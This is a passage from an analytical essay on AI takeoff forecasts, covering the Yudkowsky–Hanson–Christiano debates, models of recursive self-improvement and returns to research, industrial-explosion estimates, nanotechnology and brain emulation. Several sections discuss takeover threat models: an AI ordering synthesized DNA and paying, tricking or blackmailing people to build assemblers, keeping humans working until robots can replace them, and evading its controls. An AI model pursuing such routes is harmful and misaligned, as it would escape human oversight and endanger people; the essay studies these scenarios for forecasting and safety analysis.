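The field has nevertheless become very concentrated at the top, because few companies can afford to train the largest models. This matters for a reason Hanson himself lists. A company with more money can train a better model, and the income from that model helps pay for the next. Competition has also eroded Nvidia's lead in AI chips more slowly than Christiano expected. He predicted in 2021 that Nvidia would lose its large markup on these chips and fall behind other companies exposed to AI, but it was still the dominant supplier in 2026.

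Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson on generality. In his 2008 post "I Heart Cyc", Hanson praised a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts one by one. The systems that succeeded instead apply general learning methods to huge collections of data, and a single model can translate, write programs and do mathematics. In 2021 Yudkowsky said progress had moved even further from Hanson's expectations than he himself had predicted, and counted that as his own error. But building these systems also took vast quantities of human writing and a large industry, which is closer to Hanson's thousands of small insights than to one brilliant design.

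Useful but limited AI also came first, as Christiano expected. In a discussion with Yudkowsky about Codex, an early programming assistant from OpenAI, Christiano suggested that its value might start below $10 million a year and double annually, which gives less than $320 million after five years. In late 2025, Anthropic announced that its own programming assistant was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. Christiano was right that such tools would become steadily more valuable, but their value grew faster than in his example.

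He was closer on investment. He described a world that put trillions of dollars into AI, with enormous new chip production and revenues probably also in the trillions, and Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on Yudkowsky's own model. By 2026 investment had reached the historic scale described earlier, although AI companies' revenues were far below the trillions.

The two men also recorded forecasts on one testable question. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano put the chance that an AI could win gold by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced experimental models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO*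 (2025).

Commenters disagreed about whether this result met the exact terms, but it was much closer to Yudkowsky's side. Anyone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky about twice as much on this kind of question, because he gave the result twice the probability Christiano did. Christiano had proposed roughly that adjustment, then conceded that neither of them had thought about the forecast very carefully. He had also said he would adjust less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems. Epoch AI judged the five solved problems no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth much harder than anything AI had solved. Two companies also reached the same score at the same time, which is the sort of result Hanson would have expected.

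None of this tests what happens once AI can do AI research by itself, which is where the three men differ most. Yudkowsky agreed in 2021 that a year of 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. In the mid-2020s, world output was still growing at about 3% a year, which fits both a boom that has yet to start and Yudkowsky's expectation that there will be no boom before the world ends. Christiano asked for a bet on it and pointed out that Yudkowsky could not win until everyone was about to die.

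## Mathematical models of self-improvement

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano all expected AI to help improve AI, but disagreed about how strongly each improvement would speed up the next. A mathematical model expresses that strength as a number, which people can try to measure. A small difference in that number can determine whether progress dies away or keeps accelerating.

### Bostrom's equation

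Bostrom's model, as *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, is a single equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so when it is high, a given amount of effort achieves little. Bostrom expected effort to rise after AI reached human level, at first because success would attract investment and later because the AI would do most of the work itself.

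Suppose the AI already does all the work, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is a constant R, then

dI/dt = aI/R, which gives I(t) = I₀e^(at/R)

where I₀ is the starting level and a is a constant. This is exponential growth, as with compound interest. If the first doubling takes a year, every later one does too, and ten years bring a 1,024-fold rise.

Now suppose that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent is also half as hard to improve. With R = b/I,

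dI/dt = (a/b)I², which gives I(t) = I₀ / (1 − (a/b)I₀t)

Each doubling now takes half as long as the one before, as in the earlier example of a leader and its follower. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. At the end of those two years, the denominator reaches zero and intelligence becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a singularity, which is a narrower use of the word than Vinge's.

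No real system could follow that curve for long. Matter and energy are finite, algorithms can only be improved so far, and easy improvements run out, so recalcitrance eventually rises. Every round of improvement also takes time. But the curve needn't hold for long to matter, because intelligence on it has already risen a thousandfold just before the two years are up.

The reading guide points out that the equation is true by definition. Any prediction has to come from assumptions about how effort and recalcitrance would change, and Bostrom gave few numbers for either. He thought recalcitrance might drop suddenly if a project found one last key insight when everything else was ready. A commenter replied that this rarely happens on a large scale and that the same argument could be made about any technology.

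More effort doesn't always bring proportionally faster progress. In the guide's example of renewable energy, government research funding rose steeply around 1980 and then fell, but several measures of progress stayed on nearly straight lines throughout. This is only one case, and research can take years to produce results, but it is a reason to measure the effect of effort instead of assuming it.

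### The Chicago pile

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated self-improvement as an investment and asked how much thinking ability an AI would gain by using what it has to improve itself. He called this gain the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and illustrated it with the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, achieved in Chicago on 2 December 1942. He later used the same nuclear comparison to argue against Christiano.

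The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team stacked bricks of uranium and graphite, with neutron-absorbing rods. The important number was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. As the team pulled a rod out in steps, the neutron level rose and then levelled off each time, because k was still below 1. Then they pulled it out another twelve inches and k reached 1.0006. The level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

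The reaction grew so slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed, coming from the later decay of fission products. They lengthened the average generation from less than a ten-thousandth of a second to about a tenth of a second. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

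Fermi could build his nuclear pile safely because he had calculated in advance which layer of bricks would make it self-sustaining. Yudkowsky noted that nobody has a comparable theory of minds. He also said he was not arguing that an intelligence explosion would resemble a nuclear pile. An AI, unlike uranium, might look for a way around its controls.

He described what different values of k would mean for AI:

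- **Well below 1, a "fizzle".** Each equal step in ability takes exponentially more effort. If 1,000 units of thought yield a gain of log₁₀ 1,000 = 3 units, reinvesting them gives log₁₀ 1,003, or about 3.001. Further reinvestment adds almost nothing.
- **Slightly above 1, a "combustion".** AI raises economic growth gradually, and no single system contributes more than a small part of total progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
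- **Well above 1, an "explosion".** One system improves itself far faster than the world around it.

He favoured an explosion partly because human evolution did not need ten times as long for each new advance in intelligence, and partly because, as he had told Hanson, an AI can improve its own mind. But he had no measured value for k. He asked other researchers to write down precise curves for the returns, so that evidence could rule some out.

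### Returns to research

Between 2023 and 2025, Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and their colleagues, working at the funder Open Philanthropy and later at Forethought, modelled AI research with tools from economics. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University explains how models of this kind can produce an explosion. They start from a 1995 equation by the economist Charles Jones:

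dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, which doubles when the same work needs half as much compute. L is the number of researchers and δ their individual productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers working at once make discoveries only twice as fast. The exponent β allows for ideas becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out.

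If AI does all the research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers. The number of researchers is then compute times efficiency, or L = CA, and substituting this gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, the growth rate of A rises over time if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β, which has the same threshold but otherwise different values.)

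In the simplest case, λ is 1. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, times as much research as the one before. But the AI workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes 1.78/2, or about 0.89, times as long as the last. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 2.69 times as much research and about 1.35 times as long.

| r | Research per doubling, compared with the last | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year | Endless doublings |
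|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 53 years | Never completed |
| 1.0 | 2 times | The same | 10 years | Never completed |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 2.0 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

Ideas get harder to find at every value of r in the table. Progress can still speed up if the amount of work done per month grows fast enough, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues in general terms.

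An r above 1 is therefore not enough for a hard takeoff. At r = 1.2, a thousandfold gain takes more than six years if the first doubling takes a year, and about six months if it takes a month. Duplicated effort also slows progress. If λ is 0.5, with r still at 1.2, each doubling takes 94% as long as the one before, and the total time for an infinite series of doublings is 18 times that of the first, rather than nine times. Phil Trammell likewise argues, in a 2026 report cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

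The explosive cases assume that doubling efficiency doubles useful research effort, which would be true if AI research needed only researchers. Ord also points out that the model describes a "labour explosion", in which ever more AI researchers work at the same level, rather than an explosion of intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also spend some effort on becoming more intelligent.

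### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software efficiency and research effort have grown. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues do this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), using figures up to about 2024. Efficiency in pretraining, the main phase of training a language model, roughly tripled each year. Staff numbers at leading companies grew by a factor of two to three a year, and the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort also tripled each year. Their estimate of r is therefore ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

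A value exactly on the threshold is due in large part to rounding. Cunningham and colleagues also list other estimates of efficiency growth, ranging from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort tripled each year in every case, r would range from about 0.4 to 2.1.

Research effort is also uncertain, because AI companies don't publish how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI assistance. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort had also grown tenfold a year, the tenfold growth in efficiency would bring r back to 1.

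Evidence from other industries suggests that accumulating knowledge isn't enough to accelerate progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that steady progress in fields from farming to semiconductors has needed ever more researchers. Studies of software, including one by Eth and Davidson, also find that any help existing ideas give in finding new ones is too small to cause acceleration. An explosion would therefore have to come from the extra effort that AI supplies.

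### Has the acceleration started?

AI doesn't yet do all of AI research, so r alone cannot tell us whether progress is already feeding on itself. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute if

(returns to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

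The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining results from many tests into one score. In past data, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r is 1, each point must raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to accelerate. At that rate, 4.5 points roughly double research effort, as in the model of full automation.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has raised productivity so far. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, a figure that a later section examines. Even if that were true and the whole gain had come over those 16 points, each point would have raised productivity by only about 9%. The researchers conclude that AI progress is probably not yet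 sustaining its own acceleration.

But the 15% threshold depends on the estimate of r. The table shows the results of their formula for the range of efficiency estimates, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Growth per year | r | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
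| Pretraining, estimate the authors use | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| Whole process, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| Whole process, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. The return could also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent return would be about 17% per point.

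There are also errors in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and because research also needs experiments, it speeds up by a smaller factor than engineering does. Their conclusion is reasonable given the poor data. They expect the gain per point to keep rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Can researchers replace compute?

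AI researchers test ideas by training models, which uses compute. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for the final training of the models it released, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The rest went to experiments and other preliminary work. If automation gave a company a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, many of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

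How much the extra researchers would achieve depends on how well they can substitute for the compute used for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose research initially depends equally on researchers and compute, and the number of researchers then rises 1,000-fold while compute stays the same. If neither can replace the other, research effort doesn't rise. With an elasticity of 0.5, it almost doubles, and it can't rise past double however many more researchers are added. With an elasticity of 1 it grows about 32-fold, and with an elasticity of 2 about 270-fold.

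An elasticity below 1 would therefore stop an explosion on fixed compute, however high r was. If it were exactly 1 and the shares were equal, doubling the number of researchers would raise research effort by only 41%, so r would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. The calculation assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need, which it might.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Both also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments must grow with the models they are meant to improve. A company can run many experiments if results from small models carry over to large ones. But if only tests near full size are informative, the same chips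 will allow fewer experiments as models grow.

A company could settle much of this by randomly varying how many researchers and how much compute each team gets, though that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI workers instead of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

Compute could also limit progress because some new methods work well only in very large training runs. In the paper's extreme example, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is software efficiency and T is training compute. Once A has caught up with T, further software improvements do nothing until the company gets more chips. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected their budgets to grow. An AI working with fixed compute might look for methods that suit small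 runs, as university laboratories already do.

One experiment suggests that current AI systems quickly run out of useful ideas. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured how much they could speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The systems found their first improvements cheaply, but progress roughly levelled off by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The AI result comes from a single run and the human cost from interviews, so the comparison is rough. It is evidence that running today's systems for longer would not achieve much, but weaker evidence about what a more capable system would find.

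### Work that AI cannot speed up

Work that only people can do limits acceleration in the same way that waiting for experiments does. If such work made up a tenth of the research, AI could speed up the research at most tenfold. That limit would still allow a decade of progress each year, which Ord considers dangerous even if the shape of the growth curve never changes.

AI might also be good at improving only some parts of the training process. If two processes each use half the compute, even eliminating the compute used by one would only double efficiency. A program that already runs at half its chips' maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress meets the condition for acceleration for a while and then slows down. An early acceleration is therefore weak evidence that AI will reach superintelligence.

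They also think AI may first advance rapidly in work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. Improving algorithms is partly this kind of work, so AI research could accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy. The leading system might then be far better than everyone else at writing software but still unable to run a power station.

Holding compute fixed can make an explosion look less likely than it is, because it leaves out the income from each AI model that helps pay for the next. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop adds to the research loop, so progress could accelerate even if r were below 1. Some of this is already happening at the level of a single company. The economic loop is slower than improving software, though, because it requires building chips and power stations.

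### Why the length of each round matters

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but developers improve AI in rounds. They design a system, train it, and use it to help design the next one. Ord shows that improvement in rounds of fixed length can't make a system's level infinite in a finite time, as continuous improvement can. Suppose a system starts at level 1 and improves at a rate equal to the square of its level. If improvement is continuous, the level becomes infinite in the time of a single round. If the system instead adds the square of its level at the end of each round, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, which takes 15 months with rounds of three months.

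The AI's level can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shorten quickly enough. If each round takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into twice the length of the first. If the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit and the level never becomes infinite. A singularity depends mainly on how fast the rounds shorten and very little on how much each one adds, because adding just one unit per round is sufficient if they shorten quickly enough.

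The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example in 1985. If AI took over the design of computer chips, and each doubling of chip speed also doubled the designers' speed, successive doublings might take two years, one year, six months and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years. In practice, chip factories would still take time to build, however fast the designers worked.

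Training time would interfere with the research-returns model in the same way. At r = 1.2, the time per doubling halves after every six doublings. If the first doubling took six months, the model would predict a 64-fold gain after about 2.3 years. By then, efficiency would be doubling every three months, about as long as the largest training runs can take. To keep up with the predicted pace, developers would have to shorten training or get more than one doubling from each new model.

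Eth and Davidson considered the possibility that AI would shorten its own training by finding more efficient methods. They did not suggest that training could keep getting shorter indefinitely, and Ord expects each kind of self-improvement round to have a minimum length. Developing a new way of making chips takes decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools account for only a small part of its capability, so the gains would soon run out.

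Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaced human researchers and the rounds became shorter. It would then settle at a steady exponential rate, much faster than today's, and finally level off near some limit. That limit could be well below the most intelligent system possible, for instance if the AI lacked the data to learn certain skills. He expects this pattern, but it does not follow from the mathematics. The outcome depends mostly on the minimum length of a round, so he suggests that governments might require companies to report how long their rounds take.

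His results also make an explosion harder to recognise from early data. If a measure of capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would be about 310 times as high after a year. It would still be finite after any number of years, though from the first few months it might seem to be heading for infinity.

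The choice of scale can also affect whether progress seems to accelerate. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard chess rating. Each 400-point gain multiplies a program's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. The scale matters less to whether a measure grows to infinity by a certain date, because if a number becomes infinite, so does its logarithm.

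### How much intelligence alone can speed up research

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk of the drug company Pfizer models research as a choice of which idea to test next. An intelligent researcher often picks the best idea available and otherwise picks one at random. Every test takes the same time no matter who chose it. The cleverer researcher's advantage in finding the next idea that works is

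speed-up = (h + (1 − h)p) / (l + (1 − l)p)

where h and l are the chances that the cleverer and the less clever researcher pick the best idea, and p is the share of available ideas that would work. If every idea works, p is 1 and intelligence brings no advantage. If almost none do, the speed-up approaches h/l. Luuk sets h at 0.9 for a superintelligence and l at 0.1 for an ordinary researcher, so the most it can be is nine. When one idea in twenty works, it is about six.

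He then simulated whole research programmes with up to nine useless ideas for every potentially useful one. In a digital field, where a test takes one unit of time, the ordinary researcher needed about 90 units to finish and the superintelligence 10.5. In a physical field, where a test takes 100 units, the ordinary researcher needed about 8,750 units and the superintelligence about 980. The superintelligence was almost nine times as fast in both fields, but its physical research still took over 90 times as long as its digital research. Even a researcher who always chose the best idea needed about 900 units in the physical field.

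Luuk sees a dilemma here for anyone who expects a fast takeoff through new physical technology. In an easy simulation with no added useless ideas, the ordinary researcher took 22 units of time and the superintelligence took 12, so greater intelligence saved little time. When he added three useless ideas for each potentially useful one, the times rose to 98 and 13. The superintelligence's advantage grew because the ordinary researcher became slower, so a large advantage over people is compatible with slow progress.

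Required approvals reduced the advantage further. When ten important steps in the digital field each took 20 times as long as a normal test because someone had to authorise them, the superintelligence was only 2.8 times as fast as the ordinary researcher.

The limit of nine comes from the numbers Luuk chose. With l at 0.009 instead of 0.1, the formula allows a speed-up of 100, and the superintelligence in his digital simulation was about 55 times as fast. Nobody has measured l for human scientists. The model also leaves out some of the ways intelligence might help most, such as inventing a faster test or designing one experiment that answers many questions. Luuk argues that people would have to test a new method too, but concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster.

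He accepts that fast progress is more plausible in purely digital work, including much of AI research. His result is therefore a weak objection to runaway improvement in software, where compute and training time are more likely limits. It is a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's story of an AI that invents molecular nanotechnology within about a week, because that AI would have to find out which of its designs worked.

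## Engineering estimates: physical power and brain scanning

The molecular nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's story comes from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines much smaller than a cell that would build things by holding reactive molecules in the right position to bond. With the right instructions, an assembler could make almost anything that chemistry allows, including another assembler. Drexler imagined one in a bottle of chemicals, copying itself every 1,000 seconds, with each copy doing the same. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion of them. With unlimited chemicals, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but the bottle would run out long before then.

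An AI with assemblers could probably take apart anything, and might be able to scan a brain one cell at a time. Without assemblers, it would need robots, factories and microscopes, which are easier to make estimates about.

### From ordered proteins to assemblers

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter describes how an AI with only an internet connection might get its first assemblers. The AI learns to predict how proteins fold and designs a set that will fit together into a simple machine. It emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesize them to order, some of which advertised a 72-hour turnaround. Then it pays, tricks or blackmails somebody into mixing the vials the laboratories send. The resulting crude machine takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. It builds a better machine, which builds a better one still, until the AI has full nanotechnology.

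Researchers have since done much of the first step. By 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold program could predict the shapes of most proteins accurately, and biologists now use AI to design new ones. But designing one protein that folds correctly is much easier than designing dozens that work together as a programmable machine. A designer who can't simulate the result has to test it. If each order takes three days and the design takes 50 rounds of testing, the work takes about five months. A superintelligence might need far fewer rounds, but there is no good way to estimate how many.

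The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, argued in 2001 that assemblers could not work. To control a reaction, he said, a machine has to control every atom near it, not just the one it is adding. That would take many tiny fingers, and because the fingers are also made of atoms, there wouldn't be room for them all. Atoms would also stick to the fingers, so the machine couldn't release them in the right place.

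In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed machines with fingers. Ribosomes, the cell structures that build proteins, have no fingers and still assemble molecules reliably. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes need water, so machines like them could never make steel or silicon chips. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water. Drexler said they would bring molecules together mechanically, as a factory does with parts. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together would rarely produce the intended reaction.

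*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a partial answer to Smalley. Ribosomes make proteins, and some of those proteins help turn calcium and phosphorus into bone, so machinery that works in water can build hard things that aren't protein, though bone is very different from a computer chip.

Neither man had an experiment that could settle the matter. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or how accurately such manufacturing would work. Laboratories can place single atoms with the tip of a microscope, but nobody has built an assembler. Living cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, but Yudkowsky's story depends on such machines being able to build nearly anything, which cells don't prove.

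### Robots that build robots

An AI could also gain physical power without new physics. Factories already make the parts for other factories, and people do the rest of the work. If robots did that work, industry could copy itself without needing more workers.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought called this an "industrial explosion" in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) and expected it to have three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the number of robots and factories doubles about once a year. Finally, very small machines copy themselves in days or weeks. The estimate for this last stage is based on how costs have fallen as industries grew and how fast living things reproduce, so it is much weaker than the one for robots.

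*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reached the same figure of about a year by a different method. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used the US government's tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. He replaced every worker with a robot or a computer chip, included the cost of both, and calculated how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made. The robots are a minor expense. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of somebody paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output, and because a new factory is useless without people to staff it.

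His other estimates, some of them from a longer series of posts, show how much the answer depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Present US methods, everything reinvested | About 1 year |
| Present US methods, half reinvested | 20 months |
| Solar and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels, at present costs | Closer to 2 years |
| Production redesigned for robots, using the best methods since 1947 | 4 to 8 months |
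| Solar power near its engineering limits, counting only the energy industry | About 10 days to a month |

The estimate of four to eight months comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. For the last row, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates how quickly a power system could produce enough energy to build another one like it. A present-day solar plant takes about 1.6 years, longer than any other industry Binder lists. He designs a panel that is little more than plastic film and lasts only a year. Including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, this system would produce the energy needed to build it in about ten days. With factories and delays added, it could double in about 16 days. Chips and robots have longer supply chains and could easily be slower, so this figure is a limit on how fast an economy could grow rather than a forecast.

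The same limit applies to assemblers. Binder points out that a nanotechnological economy would still have to store power overnight and move it around the country, which keeps its doubling time in weeks. He can't rule out a doubling time of several days if it did everything locally. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* noted that fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days, and suggested growing robots from something similar. Binder objects to the biological comparison because the fastest microbes double in hours but can't generate electricity or move energy over long distances.

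### A slow start

Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that already consists mostly of robots, machine tools and heavy industry. He expects the first doubling of total output from today's economy to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* estimates that robot production currently doubles about every three years. Makers of humanoid robots could increase output about thirtyfold, to roughly 500,000 a year, before they ran out of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into the slow, accurate movement of a joint. Binder expects tens of millions of robots a year within a few years of AI that can do all human work. That would require many more gear factories, or robots that need fewer of these gears.

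Chips may be a harder problem. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one reader argued that chip-making is so complex and takes so long to expand that it would probably hold everything else back. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could compensate for the delays by building more capacity. The reader didn't see why spending more would fix long lead times. Binder's tables can't settle this because they group chip-making with simpler electronics, so a shortage of one particular machine wouldn't show up.

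Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, assessed nine objections to very fast growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They found most of them unlikely to be decisive, but thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted. The person who reposted to the Effective Altruism Forum Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, similarly objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This seems to me a fair criticism of the calculation, though Binder argues separately that a worldwide ban would be hard to maintain, since any country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer.

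### Why using people as material needs this step

An AI that killed everyone before machines could replace them would soon lose its power supply, because people run the power stations, repair the lines and deliver the fuel. An AI trying to keep running would therefore have a reason to keep people alive and working until robots could take over. By Binder's figures, that would take at least several years, unless assemblers came first. Until then, the AI could not make full use of the land, energy and matter that people take up.

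The AI might be able to start with a few thousand robots, a power plant and a large store of spare chips, without replacing the whole economy. But starting from a millionth of today's industry would add about 20 doublings, or 20 years if its industry doubled once a year, and the chips would have to last until the robots could make more.

People could lose control much earlier than this. An AI can pay, persuade or blackmail people and break into the systems they depend on, and human dictators have always relied on other people to do the physical work. In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, the workers who take directions from an AI might already be unable to overrule it, though they would be fairly safe as long as it needed them.

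Binder shares Chan and colleagues' worry that an automated government would need cooperation from fewer people, and points out that rulers with enough oil money can already ignore their citizens. A country with a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year would produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons.

### The steps of copying a brain

Forced uploading needs a different technology. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote the standard plan for that technology, *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Like Hanson, they thought that copying a brain needs no theory of how it thinks, and that it would be enough to record all the relevant low-level parts and know the local rules by which each part changes. They called their plan a first draft and stressed how speculative much of it was.

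The work has six steps:

1. **Preserve.** Chemicals fix the tissue so that it doesn't decay. In 2018 a team won a prize for preserving a whole pig's brain well enough for electron microscopes to see its synapses, the connections between neurons.
2. **Slice.** A machine cuts the brain into sections about 30 nanometres thick, which destroys it. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.)
3. **Image.** Microscopes photograph every section at a resolution of about 15 nanometres. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses.
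4. **Trace.** Software follows each neuron from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes.
5. **Model.** Researchers choose equations for the neurons and synapses, and fit them to recordings from living brains.
6. **Run.** A computer runs the model and connects it to a simulated or robotic body.

Moravec's robot surgeon, which copies a patient who is still awake, would have to record living cells throughout the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. In mice, the most recorded at once is about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult, whereas people can slice and photograph a dead brain with no time limit.

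### How much anyone has mapped

A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons. Researchers have complete ones only for very small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | What researchers have mapped, down to the synapses |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a tiny worm | 302 | The whole nervous system, in about ten individuals |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | A female's whole brain (2024) and a male's brain and nerve cord (2025) |
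| Mouse | 70 to 100 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex (2025), about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of temporal cortex (2024), about 0.00007% of the brain |

The human brain has more than 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. The mouse sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and researchers have checked only a small fraction of those neurons by hand. In the human sample, they had fully checked 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

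Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. The images would take up at least two zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

Tracing used to be the most expensive step. Reviewers of the human sample spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. Software has recently cut the worst errors by a factor of ten or more. A superintelligence would also help most with tracing, because tracing needs only thought and computing power.

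### What a wiring map leaves out

Researchers published the neural wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986 but still can't emulate the animal. In *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* (2026), Binder calls BAAIWorm the most advanced simulation of a whole animal. It reproduces the worm's basic movements, but its synapses never change, so it can't learn, and it doesn't copy any particular worm. Models of the fly's brain have done well at predicting which circuits control feeding and grooming. When Zanichelli and colleagues rated published models on ten features, none scored well on all ten.

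Electron microscopes show the shape of a neuron but very little of its chemistry. A synapse's effect depends on which receptors it has, and a neuron's behaviour depends on the proteins in its membrane that let charged atoms through. A commenter in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work* guessed that at least dozens of kinds of membrane protein matter, and that a scan would have to measure how densely each one covers the cell. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that the wiring map might supply most of the missing chemistry if neurons come in only a few hundred types and their shapes reveal which type they are.

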